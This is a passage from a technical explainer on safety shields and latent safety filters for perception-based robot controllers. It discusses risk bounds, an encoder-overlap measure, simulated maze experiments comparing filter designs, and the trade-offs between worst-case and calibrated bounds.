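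Even with perfect perception, the shield's guarantee weakens over time. If each allowed action carries a risk of at most λ, and the system never gets stuck, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 1% and 100 steps, this bound is 63%. Scarbro and colleagues therefore also calculate the overall risk directly, using a model that includes how often the perception network mistakes each state for another. In the taxiing study, their shield could reduce that risk compared with a shield that assumed perfect perception.

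#### What an encoder merges

Some refusals are unavoidable for robots that work from images. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) considers filters whose only input is the latent state, the numbers that an encoder network computes from each observation. If the encoder gives a safe state and an unsafe state the same numbers, the filter can't refuse an action that would be dangerous in one without also refusing it in the other.

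Real encoders rarely give two images exactly the same numbers, so Mootz and colleagues group similar encodings and similar actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe recorded actions if it accepts no recorded unsafe action.

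The limit can be proved by counting. Suppose the data contain 1,000 safe actions, and 450 of them are in cells that also contain an unsafe action. To accept no unsafe action, the filter has to refuse all of those cells, including the 450 safe actions. A filter that refuses only those cells refuses exactly 45% of the safe actions, so the limit cannot be tightened.

They measured the overlap in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. The robot knew the ball's position and speed from its own sensors, but the block, whose position changed from run to run, appeared only in the camera image. When the filter refused an action, the ball braked. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs:

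- a classifier that reads the encoding of an ordinary world model, which had trained without safety labels;
- the same arrangement, but with safety labels added to the world model's training;
- a separate encoder that trained on the safety labels alone, next to an unchanged world model.

They calibrated all three to accept at most 2% of unsafe actions. They used only one unsafe action from each of 598 runs so that the calibration data would be independent, then set the threshold at the 11th lowest danger score.

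| Result | World model only | Labels added to the world model | Separate encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, where the block was the danger | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters matched their stated coverage rate to within chance, so coverage alone would not have distinguished them. The separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions and let the ball reach as many goals as it did without a filter. It also reduced the share of runs ending in a collision from 48% without a filter to 7%. The other two filters reduced it to 4% and 1%, partly because the ball often stopped before it reached a goal.

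The world model's encoder kept almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model classified the action the same way in both scenes of every pair. The filter on the separate encoder classified both correctly in 86% of pairs. The 2% rate is an average over all dangers, so a filter with no information about the block still meets it by being conservative near walls.

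The maze also allows a direct comparison between a calibrated filter and one designed to accept no unsafe actions. On the separate encoder, a filter that refused every cell with a recorded unsafe action blocked 42–44% of safe actions in new data. It still accepted 1.1–1.3% of unsafe actions, because an unsafe action can fall into a cell where none had been recorded. A trained classifier calibrated to 1% blocked 20.5% of safe actions, about half as many.

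The overlap depends on the size of the cells, or groups of encodings. For the separate encoder, it rose to 52–54% with half as many cells and fell to 37% with twice as many. It is therefore useful for comparing encoders with the same number of cells, but not for describing a single encoder. It also doesn't limit how well the trained classifiers can perform, because they can tell apart actions in the same cell. Even a classifier that received the exact position of the block refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the one on the separate encoder, so some of the refusals came from the classifiers themselves.

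The number of goals is weaker evidence than the refusals, because the separate encoder used a different classifier in that test and Mootz and colleagues had calibrated all the filters on random actions rather than actions proposed by a planner. They trained each of the two world models only once, and they name other world models and real hardware as the next step.

### The case for each kind of bound

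The strength of a worst-case bound is that it does not depend on how often errors occur or in what order. It holds for a constant offset, for a sensor that behaves differently in winter, and for an attacker, as long as the error stays within the stated set. A calibrated bound gives no protection against someone who can choose the error. If 5% of camera images lead to a large error, the attacker will show the camera one of those. (Adversarially robust conformal prediction narrows this gap by adding an allowance for changes of a known size.)

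A worst-case bound covers a stated set of errors, and for learned perception that set usually comes from data or judgement. Geng and colleagues cite a search for failures in vision-based controllers that used a manually chosen error limit, and they point out that this rules out a formal guarantee. The limit can also come from recording 2,000 runs and treating the largest error as the worst case. If the runs are exchangeable, a new run exceeds that limit with a probability of at most 1 in 2,001. The limit is then a calibrated bound with a very small α, and like any other calibrated bound, it loses its guarantee when conditions change.

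Worst-case sets can also be too large to use, because they include the verifier's own approximations as well as real errors. A verifier may classify a working controller as unsafe because the calculation reached its branch limit. Calibration avoids this problem because it needs only recorded errors. It works for an image network that no verifier can analyse, and the computation required does not rise with the number of neurons.

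A calibrated bound does not cover the remaining fraction α of runs. The mountain car sets hold for 95% of runs and put no limit on where the car goes in the other 5%. The bound also doesn't identify which runs those are, and they may all involve the same hazard, as nearly happened with the block in the maze. Designers can choose a smaller α, but the controller then refuses more actions. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the accepted rate from 2% to 0.2%, refusals rose from 16% to 28% with the separate encoder and from 30% to 67% with the ordinary world model. With 598 calibration runs, 0.2% was also about as strict as the data allowed.
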